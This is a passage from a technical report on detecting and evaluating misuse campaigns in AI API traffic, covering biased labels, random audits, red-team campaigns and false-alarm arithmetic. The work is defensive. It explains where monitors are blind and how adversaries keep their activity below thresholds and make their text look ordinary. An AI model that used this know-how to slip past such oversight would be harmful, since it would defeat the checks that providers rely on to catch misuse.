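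This assumption is badly wrong in the example of 100 campaigns. If no harmless traffic looked like either kind of campaign, the classifier would score conspicuous campaigns 0.8 and quiet ones 0.1. The average score over the 45 labels would be (40 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.1)/45 = 0.72, so the provider would conclude that about 62 campaigns had taken place. It would still estimate the hit rate at 86%.

A less demanding assumption is that the provider misses misuse more often when it resembles harmless traffic. Bekker and Davis show that, under this assumption, the classifier's scores are too low but in the right order. The assumption seems reasonable for a phishing campaign that looks like ordinary marketing, but it does not hold for blatant misuse that went undetected because the provider had agreed not to store the customer's text.

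If e(x) is known, the provider can correct for it directly. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, count each labelled example as 1/e(x) positive examples. They also add a copy to the negative examples with weight 1 − 1/e(x), which is zero or less. In the example, each conspicuous label counts as 1.25 campaigns and each quiet one as 10. The negative weights add up to −55, which cancels the 55 campaigns hidden in the benign data. The corrected hit rate is (38 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 10)/100 = 52.5%, which matches the true rate.

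This correction relies heavily on five quiet campaigns. The new detector would most likely find none or one of them, which would make the estimate 47.5% or 57.5%. The estimate also depends on e(x). If the provider believed that it caught 20% of quiet campaigns instead of 10%, it would estimate a hit rate of 67%, or 38% if it believed that it caught 5%. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that the bias can become large when a wrong estimate of e(x) is close to zero.

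A provider will rarely know e(x), and it cannot estimate e(x) from the labels alone without assuming something about how it varies. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that e(x) depends on fewer measurements than the classifier uses. For example, if the old detector considered only the number of flagged requests, the provider could group accounts by that number and treat e(x) as constant within each group. To estimate each group's constant, the provider would need a further assumption, such as that each group contains some pattern that occurs only in misuse.

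Kumagai and colleagues use investigators' confidence instead. Rearranging the selection model gives e(x) = P(labelled | x)/P(misuse | x). If investigators are 90% sure that a labelled account was misused, and a classifier estimates that such accounts have a 9% chance of being labelled, then e(x) is 0.09/0.9, or 10%.

They tested this on six datasets with 25 to 100 labelled positives, chosen so that some kinds of positives were more likely to be labelled than others. The method's average AUC was 0.777, compared with 0.769 for a similar method that assumed a constant e(x) and 0.731 for treating all unlabelled examples as negative. The confidence values came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled examples, which a provider would not have for campaigns. On two further datasets with confidence values from human annotators, the method did about as well as the best alternatives.

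Wang and colleagues found larger gains in some cases. Their version of the weighting raised the accuracy of four PU methods by about 3 to 8 percentage points on images of handwritten digits, but by only 0.2 to 1.8 points on data about Alzheimer's disease.

None of these methods can correct for misuse that the provider never catches. If the old detector had caught no quiet campaigns, all 40 labels would be for conspicuous campaigns and have the same weight, and the estimated hit rate would be 95% however many quiet campaigns there were. Kumagai and colleagues require e(x) to be above zero for essentially all positives. But e(x) could be zero or nearly zero for customers with zero data retention, or for campaigns made up of harmless-looking requests if every investigation starts from a flagged request.

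### Card fraud and feedback loops

Banks' fraud labels are also late and selective. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that a bank's investigators can check only some of its alerts. For other payments, the bank finds out about fraud only if the customer reports it, often days later, and some customers rarely check their statements. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a real system in which the bank blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

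Still, a cardholder eventually receives a statement that lists the fraudulent payment, so for card fraud e(x) should seldom be zero and much of the problem is delay. Many misuse campaigns, however, may never receive a label. For example, someone who receives a phishing email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which company's model.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, explain that when labels arrive late for reasons unrelated to the model or the true answer, measurements of accuracy are out of date but not otherwise biased, whereas they are biased when the model's own decisions determine which cases get labels. A lender, for example, learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have. An AI provider has the opposite problem, because it investigates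 the accounts it flags and learns little about the rest.

Prati and de Faria fill in missing labels with estimated probabilities. An account under investigation might count as 0.3 of a misuse case until the investigators decide. This method corrects only part of the bias if one type of label arrives faster than the other. The estimates also cannot be checked for accounts that nobody investigates.

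Retraining can turn this blind spot into a feedback loop. Kim, Marzban and colleagues (2008), in *Using Labeled Data to Evaluate Change Detectors in a Multivariate Streaming Environment*, point out that people who respond to alarms can identify the false ones but not the events that raised no alarm. In the example, quiet campaigns are half of all campaigns but only 11% of those the old detector caught. If the provider labelled only what the new detector found, quiet campaigns would make up about 10% of the next set of labelled campaigns. Each later detector would again learn from few quiet campaigns, and the missed ones would be among its many examples labelled benign.

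A provider can at least keep records of the accounts it investigated and cleared, as well as those it banned. The cleared accounts are especially useful for training because they looked suspicious enough to investigate. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) notes a similar problem in medicine, where doctors may test both ill and healthy patients but record only the positive results. The value of e(x) then combines the chance that a doctor tests a patient with the chance that the result is recorded.

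### Random audits

Stuetzle and colleagues recognised that operators who look only at alarms would be unlikely to see new kinds of event. They suggest raising some alarms at random, so that operators occasionally examine data the detector classifies as normal. They leave open how many random alarms would be worth raising.

An AI provider can do the equivalent by investigating randomly chosen accounts. The provider sets the chance of selection itself, so it doesn't have to estimate that part of e(x). If it audits 1% of accounts, each single-account campaign it finds stands for 100 such campaigns.

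However, campaigns are rare. Suppose the provider has 100,000 accounts and each of the 55 missed campaigns uses one of them. An audit of 1,000 accounts would find 0.55 campaigns on average. The provider would have to audit about 11,000 accounts to double its five labels for quiet campaigns. At half an hour per account, this would take one person roughly three years.

Audits are much better at finding campaigns that use many accounts. A 1% sample of accounts has a 33% chance of including at least one from a campaign that uses 40, and investigators could then look for the others. Audits therefore complement account-level detectors, which are weakest when each account in a campaign sends few requests.

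The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise misuse when they see it. If they recognise only half of the quiet campaigns they examine, e(x) is half the audit rate and the provider will underestimate how many quiet campaigns there are. A reviewer who sees one request at a time might recognise almost none. Audits should therefore cover an account's recent history and its links to other accounts, although this makes each audit slower.

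Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated the cost of random audits using public fraud data. In this system, a model's score determines whether a payment is approved automatically, blocked or sent to a person. The system may automate a decision only if enough recent audits show that errors are below a limit. With a three-day wait for labels on one set of online payments, the audit rate affected the total workload as follows:

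| Audit rate | Share of payments that people reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

When there were too few audits, the system lacked enough evidence to automate decisions and people had to review more payments, but auditing too often took more time than the automation saved. The best audit rate depended on the data and on how long labels took to arrive. Fraud made up 3.7% of the payments in this test, so a provider looking for much rarer campaigns would need far more audits to get the same number of positive labels.

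### Reports from outsiders

Other companies, researchers and victims can report campaigns that the provider's detector missed. Several of the influence operations and scams in AI companies' threat reports were discovered this way. A campaign that is hard to spot in the logs can still be obvious to outsiders, though they are much less likely to notice someone using a model privately for weapons research.

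Outside reports can also help estimate how many campaigns the provider misses, through a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the provider has labelled 45 campaigns, and outsiders report 20, nine of which the provider had already caught. If the two sources are independent, the provider catches about 9/20 of all campaigns, so the total is about 100.

The estimate is too low if both sources tend to notice the same campaigns. If outsiders reported 30% of the conspicuous campaigns and 10% of the quiet ones, they would again report 20, but the provider would already know about 12 or 13 of them. The provider would then estimate a total of about 72 campaigns instead of 100.

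These reports are easy to collect, but using them may take a lot of work. An outsider may have only a website or a set of social media posts, which investigators must connect to an account before they can label any requests. By then, the text of those requests may be gone. The provider should also record outside reports of campaigns it has already caught, to keep the sources comparable.

### Red-team campaigns

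A red team is a group that a company asks to attack its own systems. It could run mock campaigns of kinds the provider has never caught, the one case PU learning cannot handle. The provider would know when each campaign began and which requests belonged to it, so these labels would be more exact than those from real incidents. Red-team data already help train request-level monitors, including the activation probe for Reflection AI's model.

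Mock campaigns may differ from real ones in ways that make them too easy to detect. Staff might use test accounts, work only in office hours and reuse the same few scripts. A classifier could learn those habits, much as Fawcett and Provost's program learned that refunded phone calls had odd cell-site numbers. Staff can also imitate only the tactics they have thought of. And because the provider decides how many mock campaigns to run, the number of mock campaigns is not evidence of how common each kind of misuse is.

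Red-team campaigns may be more valuable for measuring e(x). The provider could run them on the live service without telling its investigators and count how many the investigators catch. If they caught two of 20 quiet mock campaigns, the estimate would be 10%, though the result would be compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 32%. These tests still take investigators' time, and the red team has to avoid producing anything dangerous.

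Bekker and Davis describe a similar technique, which hides some of the labelled examples, called spies, among the unlabelled data before a classifier is trained. Unlabelled examples that score lower than every spy are then fairly safe to use as negative examples. A provider could do this with past campaigns to remove some of the undetected misuse from its benign data. The technique needs enough labels for a reliable set of spies, and spies from conspicuous campaigns would not help to identify quiet ones.

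### An untargeted detector alongside

An untargeted detector can find campaigns with none of the signs that trigger the old detector, if their text is unusual enough. Suppose it finds 20% of quiet campaigns, regardless of whether the old detector caught them. It would then find nine of the 45 that the provider missed, and the number of labelled quiet campaigns would rise from five to 14.

This produces more false alarms, and some campaigns would still escape both detectors. Cahill, Lambert and colleagues observe in *Detecting Fraud in the Real World* that sophisticated phone fraudsters expect companies to use thresholds and keep their activity on each account low enough to avoid them. Someone running a misuse campaign could do the same and also make the text look ordinary.

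The provider could therefore use the untargeted detector to choose accounts for audit instead of to raise alarms. Suppose the 10,000 most unusual accounts include 30 of the 55 missed campaigns. If the provider audits 800 of those accounts and 200 of the other 90,000, it will find about 2.5 campaigns on average, compared with 0.55 if it audits 1,000 accounts chosen at random from all 100,000.

The provider should still audit some ordinary accounts, because otherwise e(x) would be zero for any campaign that looks normal. But a campaign found there would count as 450 campaigns, compared with 12.5 for one found among the unusual accounts. Concentrating audits on unusual accounts gives the provider more training examples but a less stable estimate of the total.

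### When tactics change

Even a complete set of past campaigns would not represent future ones if attackers changed their methods. Cahill and colleagues write that both fraud and legitimate phone use change constantly, so systems that cannot learn soon become outdated. AI misuse also changes in response to enforcement. For example, users of the banned platform for virologists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

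Such changes can make detection look more successful than it is. If many of the actors behind conspicuous campaigns learned to be quiet, there might be 20 conspicuous campaigns and 80 quiet ones next year. The old detector would then catch 24 campaigns instead of 45, and the provider might conclude that misuse had nearly halved. The new detector's true hit rate would fall from 52.5% to 27%, but its hit rate on the labels would fall only from 86% to 67%.

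Random audits would eventually reveal this change, but their results also go out of date. Deng proves that past audits guarantee nothing about current risk unless there is a limit on how fast the risk can change. In the simulation with online payments, the system automated 84% of decisions when it was set to assume no change, but only 5% when it was set to allow for the risk rising each day by 2.5% of the permitted level. The drop was this large because the audits it used were about 15 days old on average.

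How well a detector transfers to new campaigns depends on what they have in common with old ones. Cahill and colleagues combine the records of many fraudsters into one profile for each type of fraud, so that their system learns the type rather than one person's habits. Olteanu and colleagues are less optimistic about anomalies in general, because known anomalies may be unrelated and have very different characteristics. For example, two campaigns that steal API keys might both show sudden use from new locations, but an influence operation and a weapons project may have nothing in common that the provider logs.

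### Testing on later campaigns

A provider can test whether a detector works on new campaigns by leaving whole campaigns out of training, but the test campaigns may still come from the same months as the training data and use the same tools. A harder test is to leave out every campaign of one type, such as all influence operations, and check whether the detector finds any of them.

The most relevant test of future performance is to train a detector on earlier campaigns and test it on later ones. Training should use only the labels that were available at the time. In the earlier drone example, the provider discovered the campaign only in July, so a detector trained on 30 June must have that campaign's traffic among its benign examples. Removing the traffic with hindsight would overstate how well the detector could have performed.

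*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides public data for a limited version of this test. It contains 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. Privacy restrictions ruled out the preferred source, real traffic from AI providers, and many of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website that listed current ones. Researchers can use the data to test how well a detector works as known jailbreaks change, but the data contain single prompts rather than campaigns, and attackers may keep their best methods off public websites.

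Testing on later campaigns does not remove the selection bias, because somebody caught those campaigns too. A detector could do equally well on this year's and last year's labels while missing most quiet campaigns in both years. The provider would need to also test on campaigns from audits, outside reports and red teams, and report the hit rate for each source separately.

### Retraining

Regular retraining lets a detector learn from new campaigns, but the most recent labels are also the least complete. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that combines two classifiers, one trained on older transactions whose labels have had time to arrive and the other on investigators' answers about recent alerts. A provider could weight the two according to how quickly tactics seem to be changing. The classifier trained on recent alerts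 would have the stronger selection bias, so it should also be trained on recent audits.

Older campaigns should probably stay in the training data. Cahill and colleagues note that new fraudsters continually replace those who stop, and a newcomer may well try a method that experienced attackers have abandoned. A detector trained only on the last few months of data could miss such a campaign.

The share of alarms that are correct can fall just because misuse becomes rarer, so a fall is not always a reason to retrain. Suppose a detector finds half of all campaigns and raises 100 false alarms a year. If the number of campaigns falls from 100 to 20 a year, the share of correct alarms drops from 33% to 9%. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend monitoring the hit rate and the share of harmless cases that the detector leaves alone, since neither changes merely because misuse becomes rarer. But the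 hit rate will change if quiet campaigns replace conspicuous ones, and the provider needs labels for the quiet campaigns to notice that change.

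## Measuring a detector when incidents are few

Even a provider that had labelled every campaign would have only a few to test a detector on, so luck would strongly affect the results. Kim and colleagues, whose events were passing boats, faced this problem in the study that introduced the hit rate and false alarm rate that Stuetzle and colleagues used.

### Nineteen boats

A camera on a barge in Portage Bay, Seattle, took a picture about every two seconds. Kim and colleagues used 5,002 pictures from one day in June 2007, and represented each as a list of 280 numbers, the average brightness of 280 rectangles. They looked through all the pictures and marked the boats, which gave 19 boat events lasting from 6 to 151 pictures and 20 quiescent (boat-free) periods lasting from 2 to 1,030. The quiescent periods had plenty of benign drift, as clouds changed the light, wind rippled the water and ducks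 swam past the camera.

Both detectors compared the latest four pictures with the 16 before them. One used the largest squared change in average brightness in any rectangle, which suits boats because a boat affects only a few rectangles. The other used the energy statistic, which compares the distances between observations in different windows with the distances within each window. It can in principle detect any kind of change. An alarm counted as a hit if it came within four pictures, or about eight seconds, of a boat's appearance.

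The brightness detector had a lower false alarm rate at almost every hit rate. Kim and colleagues used a block bootstrap to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

An ordinary bootstrap builds many new datasets by drawing observations at random from the original, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. If a result varies widely between these datasets, it depends heavily on which observations happened to be in the original. But drawing single pictures would cut the boat events into pieces and lose the connection between neighbouring pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore drew whole blocks:

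1. Draw 19 boat events from the original 19, with replacement.
2. Draw 20 quiescent periods in the same way, and alternate them with the boat events to form a new stream.
3. At each hit rate, calculate the difference between the two detectors' false alarm rates on this stream.
4. Repeat this 100 times, and use the spread of the differences to calculate a 90% confidence interval at each hit rate.

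Both detectors are tested on the same blocks each time, so an easy set of boats does not favour either one. Kim and colleagues also tried keeping each boat event with the quiescent period before it, in case the two were related, and got basically the same results.

The confidence interval included zero at every hit rate except those around 20% to 30%, so the data could not establish which detector was better overall. Kim and colleagues suggest that there were too few events. Each boat changes the hit rate by about five percentage points, and a typical bootstrap dataset contains only about 12 different boats. The false alarm rate is also less certain than one might expect from 5,002 pictures, because it can change considerably if a bootstrap dataset includes the longest quiescent period twice or not at all. The result at 20% to 30% is weak evidence, because a 90% interval would exclude zero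 about one time in ten even if the detectors were equally good, and Kim and colleagues checked many hit rates.

A provider could use the same method with campaigns as the blocks. For example, all 29 accounts of the Bangladeshi fake-news campaign would go in one block. Drawing accounts or days separately would make the results look much more certain than they are.

### Thresholds on correlated data

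Kim and colleagues also tested what happens to a threshold when successive observations are correlated. They simulated series of 20 values in which each value had a fixed correlation with the one before. The detector compared the average of the last four values with the average of the 16 before them, using the square of a standard t-test. They set the threshold at 3, which should give false alarms 10% of the time if the values are independent. In 10,000 simulations at each level of correlation, the results were:

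| Correlation between neighbouring values | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.8% |
| −0.5 | 1.8% |
| 0 | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 28.2% |
| 0.9 | 53.7% |

When neighbouring values are positively correlated, a high value tends to follow another high value, so averages of a few values vary more. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of four successive values has about twice the variance it would have if they were independent. The t-test does not allow for this, so it flags ordinary fluctuations as changes.

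A common way to set a threshold without assuming a particular distribution is to shuffle the data many times and count how often the shuffled versions exceed the threshold. In the simulations, this method gave an estimated false alarm rate of about 10% at every level of correlation, even where the true rate was 54%. The shuffled data cannot reveal this error because shuffling removes the correlation that causes it. Kim and colleagues found the same problem in the longest quiet period of the boat data.

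API traffic is probably positively correlated from one hour to the next most of the time. The share of flagged requests at 3 p.m. should resemble the share at 2 p.m., and one customer's batch job can affect many hours in a row. A threshold based on independent or shuffled data will then be too low. The random batches that Liu and colleagues used also remove the time order, so their false positive rate of 0.3% could understate the rate on consecutive traffic, even without drift.

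A better method is to run the detector on past quiescent traffic in its original order and choose a threshold that the detection stream exceeds for an acceptable share of the time. The provider needs labels to know which periods to leave out.

Estimating the false alarm rate also requires a long record. For example, 90 quiet days contain 2,160 hours, so a false alarm rate of 1% means about 22 hours above the threshold. If those hours came in three bursts, the estimate would depend on only three events. Assuming that bursts are independent and similar in length, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%.

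### What 20 incidents can establish

Suppose a detector catches all 20 campaigns in a test. If its true hit rate is p, the chance of this result is p²⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 86%. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the hit rate is therefore 86%, so the detector could still miss about one campaign in seven.

To show with the same confidence that the hit rate is at least 95%, the provider would need 59 incidents without a miss, and to show that it is at least 99%, the provider would need 299. If the detector caught 16 of the 20 campaigns, the observed hit rate would be 80%, but the lower bound would be 60%.

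These bounds account for chance but not for bias. They assume that the test campaigns are a random sample of those the detector will face, but labelled campaigns tend to be the ones that were easier to catch.

Comparing two detectors is also difficult. Suppose detector A catches 16 of the 20 campaigns and detector B catches 12. Both catch 11, A alone catches five, B alone catches one, and both miss three. Only the six campaigns on which they disagree help show which is better. If the detectors were equally good, each of those six would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The gap of 20 percentage points between their detection rates could therefore easily be due to chance.

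### Eight real alarms out of 108

Suppose a provider monitors 100,000 accounts, and campaigns begin on 10 of them each day. Suppose also that its detector catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other accounts each day. It would raise eight correct alarms and about 100 false ones a day, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

The general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

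precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of accounts with an onset, h is the hit rate and f is the share of other accounts with a false alarm. The table shows how the result changes if one of these numbers changes.

| Situation | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Hit rate of 100% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| False alarms on 0.01% of accounts | 8 | 10 | 44% |
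| One onset a day | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% |

Reducing false alarms by a factor of ten would improve precision greatly, while finding every campaign would barely improve it. This helps a provider with few incidents, because it has plenty of ordinary traffic on which to measure false alarms. If the 80% hit rate came from catching 16 of 20 campaigns, the true rate might be 60%, but precision would still be about 6%.

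Test data with too many attacks can hide this problem. If half the accounts in a test were malicious, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as email. In test data that also included normal activity, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors they built had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

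A provider could have a language model check the alarms before people see them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on security alerts. The model reduced false alerts from about 33 a day to three, but it also dismissed between a third and a half of the alerts in which an attack was visible to it. Of the 39 attacks the system had detected, 12 to 17 were left with no alert. If such a filter removed 90% of the false alarms in the example and 40% of the real ones, about 5 of the remaining 15 alarms would be real, but the hit rate would fall from 80% to 48%. A provider should therefore measure the whole system, including any filter.

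### Scoring alarms by timeliness

A hit rate treats an alarm in the first minute of the tolerance window the same as one in the last. In *Activity Monitoring*, Fawcett and Provost (1999) proposed a framework that scores alarms by their timeliness. It applies to fraud, computer intrusion, equipment faults and other cases where a change in behaviour must be noticed quickly. A correct alarm has a benefit that depends on when it comes, and a false alarm carries a penalty.

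For example, suppose a campaign sends 200 harmful requests a day for 21 days, and the tolerance window is seven days. Alarms after one day and after six days both count as hits, while an alarm after eight days is a miss. If the benefit is the number of harmful requests the provider can still prevent, the three alarms are worth 4,000, 3,000 and 2,600, so the alarm after eight days is worth nearly as much as the one after six.

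In a later talk, also called *Activity Monitoring*, Provost (2001) noted that repeated alarms do not all have equal value, and that false alarms should be counted per unit of time. This lets us compare detectors that examine different things, such as requests and accounts. A detector that raises a false alarm on 0.001% of 17 million daily requests produces 170 false alarms a day, while one that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of 100,000 accounts each day produces 100, although its percentage is a hundred times as high.

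*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) uses "false alarm rate" in yet another sense, to mean the share of alarms that are false. By that definition, the rate in the example of 108 alarms is 93%.

This kind of evaluation usually uses an activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve, which plots the average time to detection against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. *Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance* (Jiang, Cooper and Neill, 2009) explains that the detection time for a missed event is counted as the event's full duration, plus an optional penalty.

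That penalty can change the result a lot. Suppose a detector catches 16 of 20 campaigns after an average of three days and misses four that each last 21 days. The average detection time is 6.6 days without a penalty, and 12.6 days if 30 days are added for each miss. Without a penalty, missing a two-day campaign scores better than catching a two-month campaign on its third day. A provider should therefore report the number of misses alongside the average.

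Jiang and colleagues also point out that the standard curve treats every alarm as a separate investigation. But staff who have just dismissed an alarm would probably ignore another with the same cause the next day. They might also wait for two days of high scores before investigating. Jiang and colleagues' generalised curve counts only the investigations that staff following such a rule would start.

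They tested this on a year of emergency department visits in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with simulated disease outbreaks added. For one widely used detection program, waiting for two consecutive alerts led to earlier detection of influenza at every false alarm rate they considered. The two-day rule removes many isolated false alarms, so the program can use a lower threshold. The rule also narrowed the gap between two other systems. A provider should therefore decide how its staff will respond to alarms before it compares detectors.

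Adding simulated events to real background data also provides more test cases. Jiang and colleagues created 240 outbreaks of each of two diseases, far more than one county would have in a year. But they generated the patients' symptoms from the model behind one of the systems being tested, which probably gave that system an advantage. A provider that tests on simulated campaigns should not generate them with the model or assumptions it used to build the detector.

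### A fair test

A fair test keeps each campaign entirely in either the training data or the test data. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) shows how much related examples in both sets can inflate a result. One detector, which used details such as tool names and response lengths but not the content, had an AUC of 0.898 when sessions from the same task could appear in both sets and 0.640 when they could not. It had apparently learned to recognise the tasks as well as the attacks.

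Splitting data by account can still put some of a campaign's accounts in the training data and others in the test data. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, splits simulated API traffic by account and by time, reasoning that separate accounts mean separate campaigns, but the distillation campaigns in that simulation average about 12 accounts each.

A provider can test a detector on later campaigns by retraining it repeatedly, instead of choosing a single cut-off date. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021), a study of disease outbreak detection, retrains its model at every time step on all the earlier data and then tests it on the next step. A provider could do this monthly, using only the labels it had at the time. It would use each new campaign first to test the detector and later to train it, which makes good use of a small number of incidents. If investigators had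 already labelled some of a campaign's accounts, catching its remaining accounts should not count as detecting a new campaign.

The test traffic should be a continuous record that includes holidays, product launches and new customers, because removing awkward but harmless cases would make the detector look better. In Abbasi and colleagues' study, the same detector's precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7% when only the share of harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks changed. The provider should also fix the threshold, the tolerance window and the definition of onset before it looks at the test data.

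Two comparisons would show whether the targeted detector is worthwhile. Comparing it with an untargeted detector on the same traffic would show whether the labelled campaigns help. Comparing it with a plain classifier that raises an alarm on any single high score would show whether combining evidence over time helps. The provider could also include random alarms to check that the tolerance window doesn't make a high hit rate too easy to achieve.

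All of these detectors should create the same amount of work for analysts. A daily limit on analyst hours is fairer than a daily limit on alarms, because some alarms take longer to investigate. An alarm on one account may take half an hour, while an alarm on a window of 1,500 queries from many customers may take most of a day. With eight hours a day, the detector that identifies accounts could raise 16 alarms, but the one that identifies windows could raise only one or two. The security system in *AI 2* works with something similar to an alarm limit, showing analysts only a very small set of unusual events and learning from their answers.

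Analysts should also check a sample of the apparent false alarms, without knowing which detector raised them, because some may be campaigns that nobody had found. This matters most for the untargeted detector, which might find unfamiliar campaigns that would otherwise be counted as false alarms.

Lee's simulation shows how much the labels can affect a score. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 99.3% of harmful sessions when scored against the true labels, but only 37.9% when scored against the delayed and partly wrong labels that a provider would usually have. The bias is the opposite of that in the earlier example of 100 campaigns, where selective labels made the hit rate look too high. The provider's labels in the simulation also count wrongly suspended harmless accounts as harmful, so a detector that correctly leaves those accounts unflagged is scored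 as having missed them.

### No public test on real campaigns

No published study appears to have tested a detector on the onsets of real misuse campaigns in AI API traffic. In the closest studies, Liu and colleagues used test windows that contained no onsets, Alfano and colleagues did not measure how soon their monitor detected a campaign, and Fawcett and Provost studied phone fraud.

Lee knows of no public dataset that labels API sessions as harmless or malicious, and says providers would not want to release one because it would reveal how much misuse they had missed, create legal risks and show attackers which behaviour the detectors recognise. Lee has published a simulated dataset that could support a first test of onset detection. Its distillation campaigns send harmless-looking traffic for days before they begin to extract the model's knowledge, so researchers could measure how long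 a detector takes to notice the change. However, Lee chose the length of each phase and many other settings by judgement, so good results would not show that a detector works on real campaigns.

A provider could publish the results of a test without releasing any traffic. It would need to give the number of campaigns, the hits and misses, the detection delays and the number of false alarms a day, along with how it found each campaign. Several providers could also run the same test and combine their counts. Five providers with 12 incidents each would have 60 in total. If the detector caught every one, the lower bound on the hit rate would be 95%, compared with 78% for a single provider whose 12 incidents were all caught. The providers would first have to identify any campaigns that had used more than one provider's models, to avoid counting them twice.
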